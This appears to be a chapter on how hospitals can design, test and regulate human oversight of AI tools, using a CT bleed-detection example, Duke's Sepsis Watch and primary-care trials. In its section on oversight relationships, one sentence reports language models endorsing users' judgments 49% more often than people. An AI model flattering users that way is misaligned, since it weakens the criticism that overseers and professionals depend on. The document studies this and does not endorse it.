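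Some decisions are assigned to the wrong discipline. The alert threshold, for example, can easily be left to the engineers because it looks like a technical setting, but it determines how many false alarms the hospital accepts to avoid one missed bleed.

Professions that study people focus on different things. *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?* (Mazarakis, Bernhard-Skala and colleagues, 2023) compares five of them. Human factors focuses on human capability and control, psychology and human-computer interaction on autonomy and trust, adult education on how different groups learn, and information science on how people seek and use information. A team that hires only one of these specialists may design a good screen but fail to plan training for the night staff.

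### A plan for the human side of the project

A human factors integration plan sets out who will do which human-factors work, when, and how the results will affect the design. It accompanies the engineering plan and covers the system's whole life. Armed forces developed the practice. The US Army's version has seven domains, including the number of staff a system needs, the abilities they must have, their training and their safety. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar approach in the early 1990s and later added a social and organisational domain.

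In an AI project, such a plan could have five checkpoints:

- Before anyone collects data, the team agrees who will oversee the tool and which errors that person must catch.
- Before the engineers settle on a model, they and the clinicians agree on the alert threshold and on the outputs that the screen will need.
- Before the engineers build the interface, future overseers try a mock-up that contains real model outputs, including wrong ones.
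- Before release, the tool runs on live cases without showing anyone its alerts, and overseers then take a test.
- Before every update, the team checks which of its earlier findings still hold.

The last checkpoint matters more for AI than for a helicopter, whose controls may stay the same for years. In its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, asks developers to provide new training each time they update the software. A team that releases updates every month would find this hard, so it might retrain overseers only when an update changes what they see or which errors they have to catch.

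Freezing the model between updates would make this easier. Grote (2023), in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that freezing also has a drawback, because in acute medicine a model that keeps learning might make a life-saving decision.

### One requirement passes through the team

Suppose the hospital's safety officer writes that "the radiologist must notice a missed bleed within two minutes". Everyone can agree to this and mean something different. An engineer will take "missed" to mean that the AI tool did not flag the bleed, while a radiologist may take it to mean that she failed to report it. The two minutes could start when the scan arrives or when she opens it. The human-factors specialist therefore gets the team to agree on a more precise version: when a radiologist opens a scan with a bleed that the tool has not flagged, she finds it within two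 minutes in at least 90% of cases.

The engineers need a target for the model. In this invented example, the hospital takes 200 head scans a day, and 20 of them show bleeding. A flagged scan takes three minutes to check, and an unflagged one takes two.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 18 | 19 |
| Bleeds missed by the tool | 2 | 1 |
| False flags | 9 | 27 |
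| Time for flagged scans | 81 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Time for unflagged scans | 346 minutes | 308 minutes |
| Total reading time | 427 minutes | 446 minutes |

The lower threshold adds only 19 minutes a day to the radiologists' work, so they may well prefer it. But the alerts also go to the emergency team, whose doctors would get 18 more false ones a day. The lower threshold also makes the requirement harder to meet, because there would be one missed bleed in every 154 unflagged scans instead of one in about 87, which makes each one easier to overlook.

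The designer turns the requirement into interface elements. Unflagged scans have no green tick, because a tick would make the radiologist more likely to skim them. After reading a scan, the radiologist can press a button to see areas that the model scored as slightly suspicious. This button only works with a model that scores each area separately. If the engineers later find a more accurate model that scores only whole scans, the team has to choose between missing fewer bleeds and helping the radiologist find the ones that the tool misses.

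The hospital's managers need a staffing rule. If five scans arrive together, the radiologist opens the fifth at least eight minutes after it arrives. The agreed wording counts time only from when she opens a scan, so the hospital could meet the requirement while patients wait for hours. A patient representative might be the first to object. The team could add a rule that a second radiologist steps in once any scan has waited 20 minutes, but the hospital would then pay for someone on call.

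Finally, the team needs to test the arrangement. Radiologists could read what looks like an ordinary list of scans, 50 of which contain bleeds that the tool missed. If they find 45 of these in time, they reach the 90% target, although with so few scans the true rate could be between about 79% and 96%. The safety officer may therefore ask for 200 scans, which would take more of the radiologists' time. The lawyers may want to keep each person's results as evidence that the arrangement is safe, while the radiologists may fear that those results will be used against them in a malpractice case.

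### Where cooperation breaks down

Two interview studies from 2022 describe the usual problems. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. They found that teams had particular trouble setting requirements, obtaining training data, and fitting the model into the product.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations for *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions*. In ordinary software, designers can plan the interface while engineers build the system behind it, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. This division causes trouble with AI because designers cannot plan for a model's mistakes without knowing what they look like. Teams got around this with "leaky abstractions", rough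 representations that show one profession details of another's work. A mock-up containing real model outputs would be an example.

Both studies predate most companies' use of large language models. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some of the problems remain, such as the late involvement of outsiders that Kallina and colleagues found and the gap between two overseers that Gaube and colleagues' template revealed in hiring. Such a template at least gives every profession a shared document to debate.

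Designers who join late can change how an alert looks but not what the model outputs. Grote reports that organisations have adopted human-factors knowledge more easily for developing particular interfaces than for dividing tasks between people and machines or designing jobs.

Professions also use different words for the same thing. According to Grote, work on explainable AI echoes older human-factors ideas such as mental models and situation awareness, but rarely refers to them. It is harder to spot when people use the same word for different things. As the two-minute requirement shows, a team can find out only when the test fails.

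If the law prevents a hospital from sending patients' scans to the vendor, the designers have to design the screens using tidy, invented examples, and may not see a blurred scan until after launch. Grote describes a related gap in knowledge. The organisation that orders a system is usually accountable for the quality of the training data, but does not know enough about validation to judge what quality the developers need. The developers do not always realise how hard it is to provide good data.

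### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. In October 2015, clinicians at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, proposed a project to detect it sooner. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project became Sepsis Watch. The design team included data scientists, statisticians, emergency and intensive-care doctors, hospital IT leaders and nurses from the rapid response team, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital.

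An earlier alert system at Duke had worn out the staff without improving outcomes. The team therefore sent the new alerts to one rapid response nurse per shift instead of every emergency doctor. The model estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria for it. The nurse sees the results as coloured cards on a tablet, reads the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse tracks the "bundle", a set of tests and treatments, some due within three hours and others within six.

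The professions made several trade-offs. Clinical leaders chose better predictions over explanations, since the treatment is largely the same whatever caused the sepsis. The engineers left one part of the model out of the first version because it added little accuracy for the work involved. The team set the alert threshold to suit one nurse, who could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. After trying the first version, the team removed a "snooze" function that hid patients for 12 hours.

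Sepsis Watch ran on live data for three months before any nurse used it, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven more were at high risk. Rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had hardly worked together before, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building contacts between them in the last four weeks before launch. The system went live on 5 November 2018, and its first user was a nurse who had helped design it.

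Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. When phoning doctors, nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned details from the record to show that they had looked at the case. Doctors found the calls disruptive but harder to ignore than automatic alerts. Some had feared that the programme would expose them to lawsuits, and some asked the nurses to explain the model's scores, which came without explanations.

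*Repairing Innovation* describes how nurses repaired the routines and lines of authority that a new tool had disrupted, partly by managing the doctors' feelings. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that it is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that copied the software but gave the tablet that runs it to someone with no time for tactful phone calls would probably get much less out of it.

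The arrangement also had limits as oversight. One nurse said of doctors who were not worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them." Her deference was reasonable because she had only seen the patient on a screen, but it meant that a doctor's mistaken reassurance could go unchallenged. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before calling, which used up some of the time the early warning had gained. The team kept making changes in response to staff feedback. For example, it stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whom the doctor had already treated or clearly ruled out.

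### What Duke measured

The published results cover the model and staff opinions much more than the patients. Sendak and colleagues give patient figures only for the period before launch. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department over six months, 50.9% received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The later trial enrolled 32,003 patients and had no control group, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registration.

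Stronger claims come from less formal sources. HIMSS, a health information technology association, states in an article about its own scheme for rating hospitals' electronic records that the programme reduced Duke's sepsis mortality rate by 31%. However, mortality rates can also fall because a hospital has started to detect milder cases. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, claims that performance on the three-hour bundle doubled. It cannot have doubled from 50.9%, because the result would exceed 100%, so the claim must use another measure or an earlier starting point.

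*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a hospital study of a different model, shows what a published result could look like. It compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. Bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. The researchers believed their study was the first to link a deep-learning model in use to better outcomes for sepsis patients, so they evidently knew of no such result from Duke. Their study was not randomised either.

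Duke's model itself seems to work well at other sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments outside Duke. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis higher 91% to 96% of the time. The test did not measure whether nurses there could get a busy doctor to act on the ranking.

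Neither Sendak and colleagues nor Sandhu and colleagues report how often nurses dismissed correct alerts or doctors wrongly overruled them. Sandhu and colleagues did not interview patients, and four of their 15 participants had helped develop the system. Elish, who studies how people take the blame for automated systems, provided some outside scrutiny. Her early fieldwork included about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation (Elish, 2018). *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) explains that the research institute Data & Society had separate funding for its evaluation. However, Elish also co-authored Sendak's paper.

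### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks's theory in *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) fits the nurses' experience. She argues that professional expertise develops through dealings with other people, so the ability to oversee an AI system must depend on those dealings too. She names three kinds of relationship: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Most accounts of oversight concentrate on one person and one system.

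AI could weaken the first kind. A radiologist who sees a confident AI score has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. This agreement may make criticism from colleagues harder to take.

At Duke, cooperation improved as nurses and doctors got used to each other. But good relations can also discourage objections, because a nurse who needs a doctor to keep answering her calls has a reason not to press an objection. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Banks allows for this problem, since she thinks professional relationships matter most when they involve conflict.

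Her essay is an opinion piece and does not test the theory. A hospital could run a fairly simple test by checking whether overseers who often consult their colleagues catch more deliberately planted errors, though better overseers might also be more likely to consult colleagues.

### Have human-factors specialists been missing?

Grote wrote in 2023 that the human-factors community had been "strangely quiet" about AI. She found few papers in the journal *Ergonomics* on systems that learn and act by themselves. She suggests that researchers' high standards of evidence make them timid about new technology. Other critics she cites say that the field's methods are complex and impractical, that it has not kept pace with technology, and that its specialists resist the fact that firms put money first.

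There are signs that human-factors specialists are becoming more involved in AI development. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gave the US government 11 recommendations, one of which would require developers of safety-critical AI to show that representative users can detect its failures and take over in time, even when their attention is low. Much of the recent research on overseers also draws on human factors. These examples suggest that specialists are writing about AI, but a survey of who sits on development teams would be stronger evidence of their involvement. The society also has an interest in recommending its members' skills.

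The claim that human factors has been absent from AI projects may need some qualification, because projects may have used its ideas without involving its specialists. Sendak and colleagues list no human-factors specialist on the Sepsis Watch design team, yet the team watched people at work, limited the alerts to what one nurse could handle and redesigned the screen with its users. Sandhu's interviewers also built their questions around situation awareness, a human-factors concept. But Duke had experienced clinicians involved at every step and a failed alert system to learn from, and teams without these resources seem unlikely to rediscover the same ideas.

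### What cooperation costs

Duke planned a 12-month pilot and took more than two years to launch it. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainee doctors who helped. Some of that time went into computer infrastructure that now serves other projects, so a second tool should take less work, though a small hospital would still find it hard to spare nurses for the project.

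Responsibility can also become diluted. Suppose the CT tool goes into use and radiologists overlook half of the bleeds it misses. The engineers can point out that the model met its target, the designers that everyone approved the screen, and the managers that they followed the staffing rule. One person could be accountable for the whole requirement, but Grote argues that accountability should go with control, and no single department controls the threshold, the screen and the rota. Accountability would then fall to a senior manager, who probably knows the least about the details.

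Experts may also find a problem but be unable to delay the release, as happened to the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants developers to be liable for how their systems perform, which would give managers a financial reason to listen. A project could also give the human-factors specialist a narrow veto. If radiologists found fewer than 90% of the missed bleeds in the test, the specialist could stop the release until the team fixed the cause. The team would have to agree on that threshold before anyone saw the results, because lowering it is much easier than redesigning the tool when a launch date is approaching.

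## Testing whether people and AI work well together

Before a team can stop a release because radiologists failed a test, it has to decide what the test should measure. Most projects already measure the model's accuracy and its users' satisfaction, but neither measurement shows whether radiologists catch the model's errors.

### Why accuracy and satisfaction are not enough

Two equally accurate models can help people to different degrees. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the AUC was 0.1 higher, the gain in accuracy from combining person and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was about two percentage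 points larger.

Satisfaction can mislead even more. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with three years of training saw each patient, wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice never affected anyone's treatment. The physician later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

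The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were also mixed. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

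On average the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, although they had been trained to treat the advice as potentially flawed. They also knew that their plans would not be used, which may have made them less careful. In a survey, the health workers would have rated this arrangement a success even though they were hardly separating good advice from bad.

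### Person alone, AI alone and both together

A better test compares three scores on the same kind of cases. Suppose a radiologist alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, the CT tool alone reads 90 correctly, and the radiologist with the tool reads 87.

- Gain over the person: 87 − 80 = 7 points
- Gain over the better of the two: 87 − 90 = −3 points

The tool improves the radiologist's result by seven points, but the pair does worse than the tool alone, so it doesn't meet the requirement for complementarity. Researchers who didn't measure the tool's performance by itself would report the seven-point gain as a success.

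The table shows one way in which the 87 could come about.

| Who is right when working alone | Scans | Right when working together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 |
| Only the tool | 16 | 10 |
| Only the radiologist | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

The radiologist and the tool disagree on 22 scans, and she settles 13 of those disagreements correctly. She would have to settle at least 17 correctly for the pair to get more scans right than the tool does alone. If she settled all 22 correctly, the pair would get 96 scans right. The team can use such a table to see where to look for improvements, in this case at the six scans where she wrongly overrode the tool and the three where she wrongly accepted its answer.

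*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a particular task, dataset and protocol, so a person and an AI may achieve it on one hospital's scans but not on another's. The paper also notes that when there are more than two possible answers, the pair may choose one that neither would have proposed alone.

A negative result does not by itself mean that the hospital should remove the radiologist, since some errors do more harm than others. The difference may also be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 87% and 90%, the hospital would need roughly 1,800 scans in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same scans. (If the same radiologist reads a scan twice, the readings should be weeks apart so that she doesn't remember it.)

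Real trials have shown similar patterns. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% in the published paper and 90% in an earlier version, *From Tool to Teammate*, higher than the doctors who worked with it. The gap between the AI and the pairs was not statistically significant, but a trial of 70 doctors could easily miss a gap of this size. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which a language model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who could use the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it.

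### What reviews of the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference, though it reviews older systems. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and reports differences as Hedges' g, in units of standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

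The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs had a small advantage (g = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so that advantage could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). One research group found both patterns by running the same experiment with different material. When sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better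 when to trust themselves. If a hospital buys a tool because it outperforms the staff, having a person oversee it may therefore give worse results than the tool alone. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an overseer who approves individual decisions does.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new studies appear. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Newer models have not removed the problem. People and AI working together still did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

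Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is consistent with the case for dividing work deliberately, though these experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but they made no significant difference in the 2024 review, and such gains don't show whether people also accepted more wrong answers. *AutoAnalysis* is a preprint and checked only 30 papers at each stage of its automated process. Results in both reviews varied so widely that neither average can predict how one hospital's tool will perform.

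People and AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the models are strong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined the diagnoses of physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups did better than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. However, the researchers pooled the answers, so no physician had to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis. People and models evidently make different mistakes, but a person who sees the model's answer and then decides alone may lose much of the benefit of combining them.

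### Six tests, from mock-up to daily use

No single test can show that oversight works, so it makes sense to run several, starting with ones that are cheap and cannot hurt a patient.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Whether radiologists find the controls and understand the display | Whether they catch errors on a busy shift |
| Simulation with realistic workload | How time pressure, interruptions and wrong outputs affect decisions | How people behave after months of routine use |
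| Seeded errors | What share of known errors overseers catch | Whether they catch errors of a kind nobody thought to plant |
| Silent trial | How accurate the tool is on the hospital's own patients, and how many alerts it produces | How anyone responds to the alerts |
| Limited deployment | Whether staff use the tool and whether care changes | Rare harms, or results in a different department |
| Continued monitoring | Whether accuracy, use or override rates are changing | Errors that both the tool and the overseer miss, unless someone rechecks a sample |

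A usability test needs few participants. If three of five radiologists cannot find the button for reporting a missed bleed, the designers know enough to move it. But even if the button is easy to find, all five may overlook the bleed when they have 30 scans waiting.

A simulation can include the pressure of a queue of waiting scans. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, recorded doctors' workload as well as their diagnoses. It found no evidence that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. The benefit of AI assistance seemed to shrink as workload rose (odds ratio 0.46 for the interaction), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.10, so this could be chance. Even so, testing at a comfortable pace could make a tool look more helpful than it will be on a night shift, so a hospital should include its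 busiest hour in the simulation.

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but nobody sees its output, as with Sepsis Watch during its first three months. The tool's errors are useful for later tests because they are real errors from the hospital's own scanners. In the Nigerian study, unlike in a silent trial, health workers saw the advice and responded to it, but a physician who had not seen it treated the patient. This requires a second consultation for every patient, but it tests the person and the AI together before either can do harm.

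For a limited deployment, the hospital should choose at random which departments or clinicians get the tool first. Otherwise the keenest will volunteer, and they may have better results even without the tool. Randomising individual patients often doesn't work, because a doctor who has learned something from the AI while treating one patient can't forget it when treating the next. But randomising whole groups provides less information per patient, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. One review of AI-read electrocardiograms treated the 22,641 patients in a group-randomised trial as equivalent to only 12,216.

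Monitoring after release finds the worst failures much more slowly than testing with seeded errors. In the earlier example, the tool with the higher threshold left 173 scans a day unflagged, two of which contained bleeds. If radiologists find 90% of those bleeds, one unflagged scan in 865 contains a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed. A colleague who rechecked ten unflagged scans a day would find one such bleed about every 87 days.

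### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors and a radiologist catches every one. This sounds convincing, but a radiologist who misses 5% of errors would also catch all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If her true miss rate is m, she catches n planted errors in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

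m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A reviewer who catches 20 errors out of 20 may still be missing one error in seven. To show a miss rate below 1%, she would have to catch 299 errors without a miss, and a single miss would raise the number needed to 473.

A hospital that reads 200 scans a day and plants two errors among them would take 150 days to collect 299 results. If ten radiologists share the work equally, each would need about four years, and the vendor will have updated the tool many times by then. The hospital is therefore unlikely to be able to prove that any one radiologist is reliable. It can measure the whole department reasonably well, although the combined result can hide poor performance on the night shift.

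The formula assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so even an easy error can reveal a serious problem, but passing an easy test is weaker evidence that oversight works. The hospital should plant the kinds of error found in the silent trial, in similar proportions, and also count how many correct outputs the radiologist overrules.

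### Overseers who know they are being tested

Airport security has used planted targets for years. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the picture was a test. The hospital could similarly insert old scans with wrong labels under invented names. The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the radiologist finished with the scan, so that the emergency team didn't prepare for a fictitious patient.

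Radiologists may learn to recognise these planted scans, because the invented patients have no earlier images and nobody on the ward has heard of them. If radiologists are more careful when a scan looks like a test, the hospital will overestimate how many natural errors they catch. It can check for this by comparing the results with those of the slower rechecks. Worse, a radiologist might dismiss a strange but genuine scan because she thinks it was planted. A rule that everyone treats every scan as real until the software identifies it as a test would help, though probably not when staff are tired during a night shift.

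Planted errors can also improve oversight while they measure it. People search less thoroughly when errors are rare, and planting more counteracts this. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. If a hospital plants errors for one month and then stops, its staff may catch a smaller share of errors without the hospital noticing.

Managers can also use these records to monitor individual employees. If a radiologist could lose her job over a low catch rate, she has a good reason to overrule the AI whenever she has doubts, which raises her score but produces false alarms. It seems fairer to tell staff that tests happen but not when, to show individual results only to the person concerned, and to give managers figures for whole shifts. Complete privacy would be hard to promise, though, because the hospital has to act if someone misses half of the planted bleeds.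 Staff and managers should agree beforehand on what happens in that case, and extra training is a better first step than a disciplinary hearing. Because 20 results are weak evidence about one person, the hospital should also retest her before drawing conclusions.

### What happened in primary care

Good results in earlier tests do not guarantee better care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced a language model that comments on clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and all those surveyed said it improved the care they gave.

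*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 of the chain's clinics, with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients. Notes and treatment plans were again better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest gain in such a setting, so smaller trials may have to measure clinicians' decisions instead of patients' outcomes.

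The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. Experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of it fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Most of the unjustified responses must have been to sound advice, because so little of the advice was bad. An overseer who ignores good warnings makes the tool nearly useless, even if they avoid the danger of accepting bad ones.

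In the British TRICORDER trial, many doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope being tested. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, studied a device that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, then uses three algorithms to look for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. They randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients.

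After a year, the practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This comparison includes all registered patients, whether or not a clinician examined them with the device. The 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each and fewer than two for every 100 patients, so even a very good detector could hardly have changed the total.

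Sources differ on how many practices stopped using the AI stethoscope. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% stopped using it or rarely used it after 12 months. *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine ICT&health, reports that 40% stopped and another 40% used it little. It also reports that clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record by hand and arrange any follow-up themselves. Of these clinicians, 61% named poor fit with their work as an important obstacle. Pillay's newsletter article *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings.

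Patients whom doctors did examine with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. Medcalf's university article on the trial, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, concludes from this that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its effect. That is plausible, but the 2.33 doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians used the device at their own discretion, so they may have picked patients they already suspected of having heart problems. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley adds, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), that the researchers could obtain linked records for only about half of the examined patients. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure also turned out not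 to have it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026).

Other heart-screening AI has done better in trials. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled three trials in which software read electrocardiograms and passed the result to the treating clinicians, sometimes as an alert in the patient's record. New diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart rose by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Doctors didn't have to use a new device, which may explain part of the difference from TRICORDER, though the tests and patients also differed.

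An algorithm's effect can also depend on what it is used with. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial of software that searches medical records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase diagnoses (10.3%, compared with 12.4% under usual care), but combining it with a patient questionnaire increased them to 15.4%.

A week of ordinary appointments in two or three practices would probably have exposed the typing problem in TRICORDER, but it took months of real deployment to see how quickly use declined.

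### What regulators ask for in medicine and aviation

Medicine already has human-factors tests, but most were designed for devices such as infusion pumps. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the manufacturer identifies critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or skips them. It then has at least 15 people from each distinct group of users try the final product under realistic conditions, records every mistake and investigates the cause.

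A small usability test can reveal problems but can't reliably estimate how often they occur. If 15 radiologists each see one wrong label and all reject it, the true rate of accepting wrong labels could still be 18%. The test also covers this error only if the manufacturer has listed rejecting a wrong label as a critical task, and not just opening the scan. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which emphasises the performance of the human-AI team over that of the model alone. The principles are not legally binding.

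DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for small, early trials of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it describe how they evaluated usability, how users' performance changed with practice, and when and why users disagreed with the system. Readers can then see whether the researchers studied the people overseeing the AI. But the guideline does not set a minimum standard for the results, and a hospital that does not publish its results has no reason to follow it.

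Aviation has firmer rules for equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification specification CS 25.1302 requires the flight deck of a large aeroplane to let a trained crew do its tasks safely and manage the errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect. Manufacturers demonstrate this with pilots in simulators and on test flights. The agency's March 2024 concept paper added human-factors objectives for machine learning, and it set more of them for systems that share a task with the crew than for systems that only assist. The agency proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

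Aviation also keeps testing its pilots. European airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where the examiner introduces faults such as an engine failure. Pilots accept these seeded errors as part of the job. The FDA guidance covers a product before it goes on sale, and the EU AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't require anyone to measure which errors they catch. A hospital could test its radiologists in a similar way for an hour twice a year, using the CT tool's latest known mistakes on scans where no patient is waiting for the result.
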